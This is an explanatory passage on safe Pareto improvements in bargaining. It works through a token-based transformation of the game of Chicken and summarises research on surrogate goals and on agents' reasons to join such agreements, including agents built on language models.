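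In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) analyze a version of Chicken with different payoffs from Alice's. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so neither expects a concession. Before playing, both agree to choose between tokens marked "dare" and "swerve", and to let the tokens determine what they do and what they pay each other.

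| Choices (first player, second player) | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the tokens are "dare" and "swerve", for instance, the second player concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both choose "dare", they randomize between crashing and both swerving. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons for choosing each token as they had for the corresponding action. They don't need to agree about who would have won, because both do at least as well as before in every case.

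If Alice is the first player, the agreement doesn't change when she gives in. In the original game, always daring gives her 5 against a normal predictor and −9 against a crazy one, while swerving when the predictor dares gives her 1, so she should dare if p(C) is below 2/7. With tokens, these payoffs become 5, −2 and 3, and the threshold is still 2/7. A normal predictor can therefore still make her swerve by raising her estimate of p(C) to 0.3. But she then loses only 2 instead of 4, and the predictor gains only 2 instead of 4. If the effort of surprising her reduced the predictor's payoff by 3, it would no longer have a reason to try.

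Alice can benefit from the agreement without having heard of crazy predictors, which is a considerable advantage over the other proposals. Her reasons for signing don't depend on how likely each kind of opponent is. But she needs to know the possible outcomes, because an opponent could still threaten her with something the agreement doesn't cover. Both sides also have to take part, so a predictor that has already bound itself to dare and crash may be unable to join.

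Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method in several ways. Players may need to destroy some of their own gains, because improving one player's outcome sometimes brings the other an unwanted gain that would change the structure of the game. Players can also sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the tokens. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in essentially every game where one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, produced improvements substantially more often than earlier ones. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study how to put surrogate goals into practice in AI agents built on language models.

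*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes three worries that could keep an agent from joining an agreement that would help everyone. Others who join might bargain more aggressively because conflict has become less harmful. Those who stay out might do the same. Or the parties might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. These conditions include assumptions about how agents expect non-participants to behave, and agents must be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments.

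To guard against more aggressive bargaining, each agent could demand only what it would have demanded if its counterpart hadn't taken part. DiGiovanni notes that this may not be enough. An agent might demand 60 per cent of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't. Researchers disagree about whether the counterpart should object to that.

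DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a stake in the threats it will receive, so it has a reason not to inflate its demands. An agent that sets its demands first has no such stake. In a commitment race, an agent may therefore commit to its demands before it has heard of safe Pareto improvements, and lose the chance to use one.
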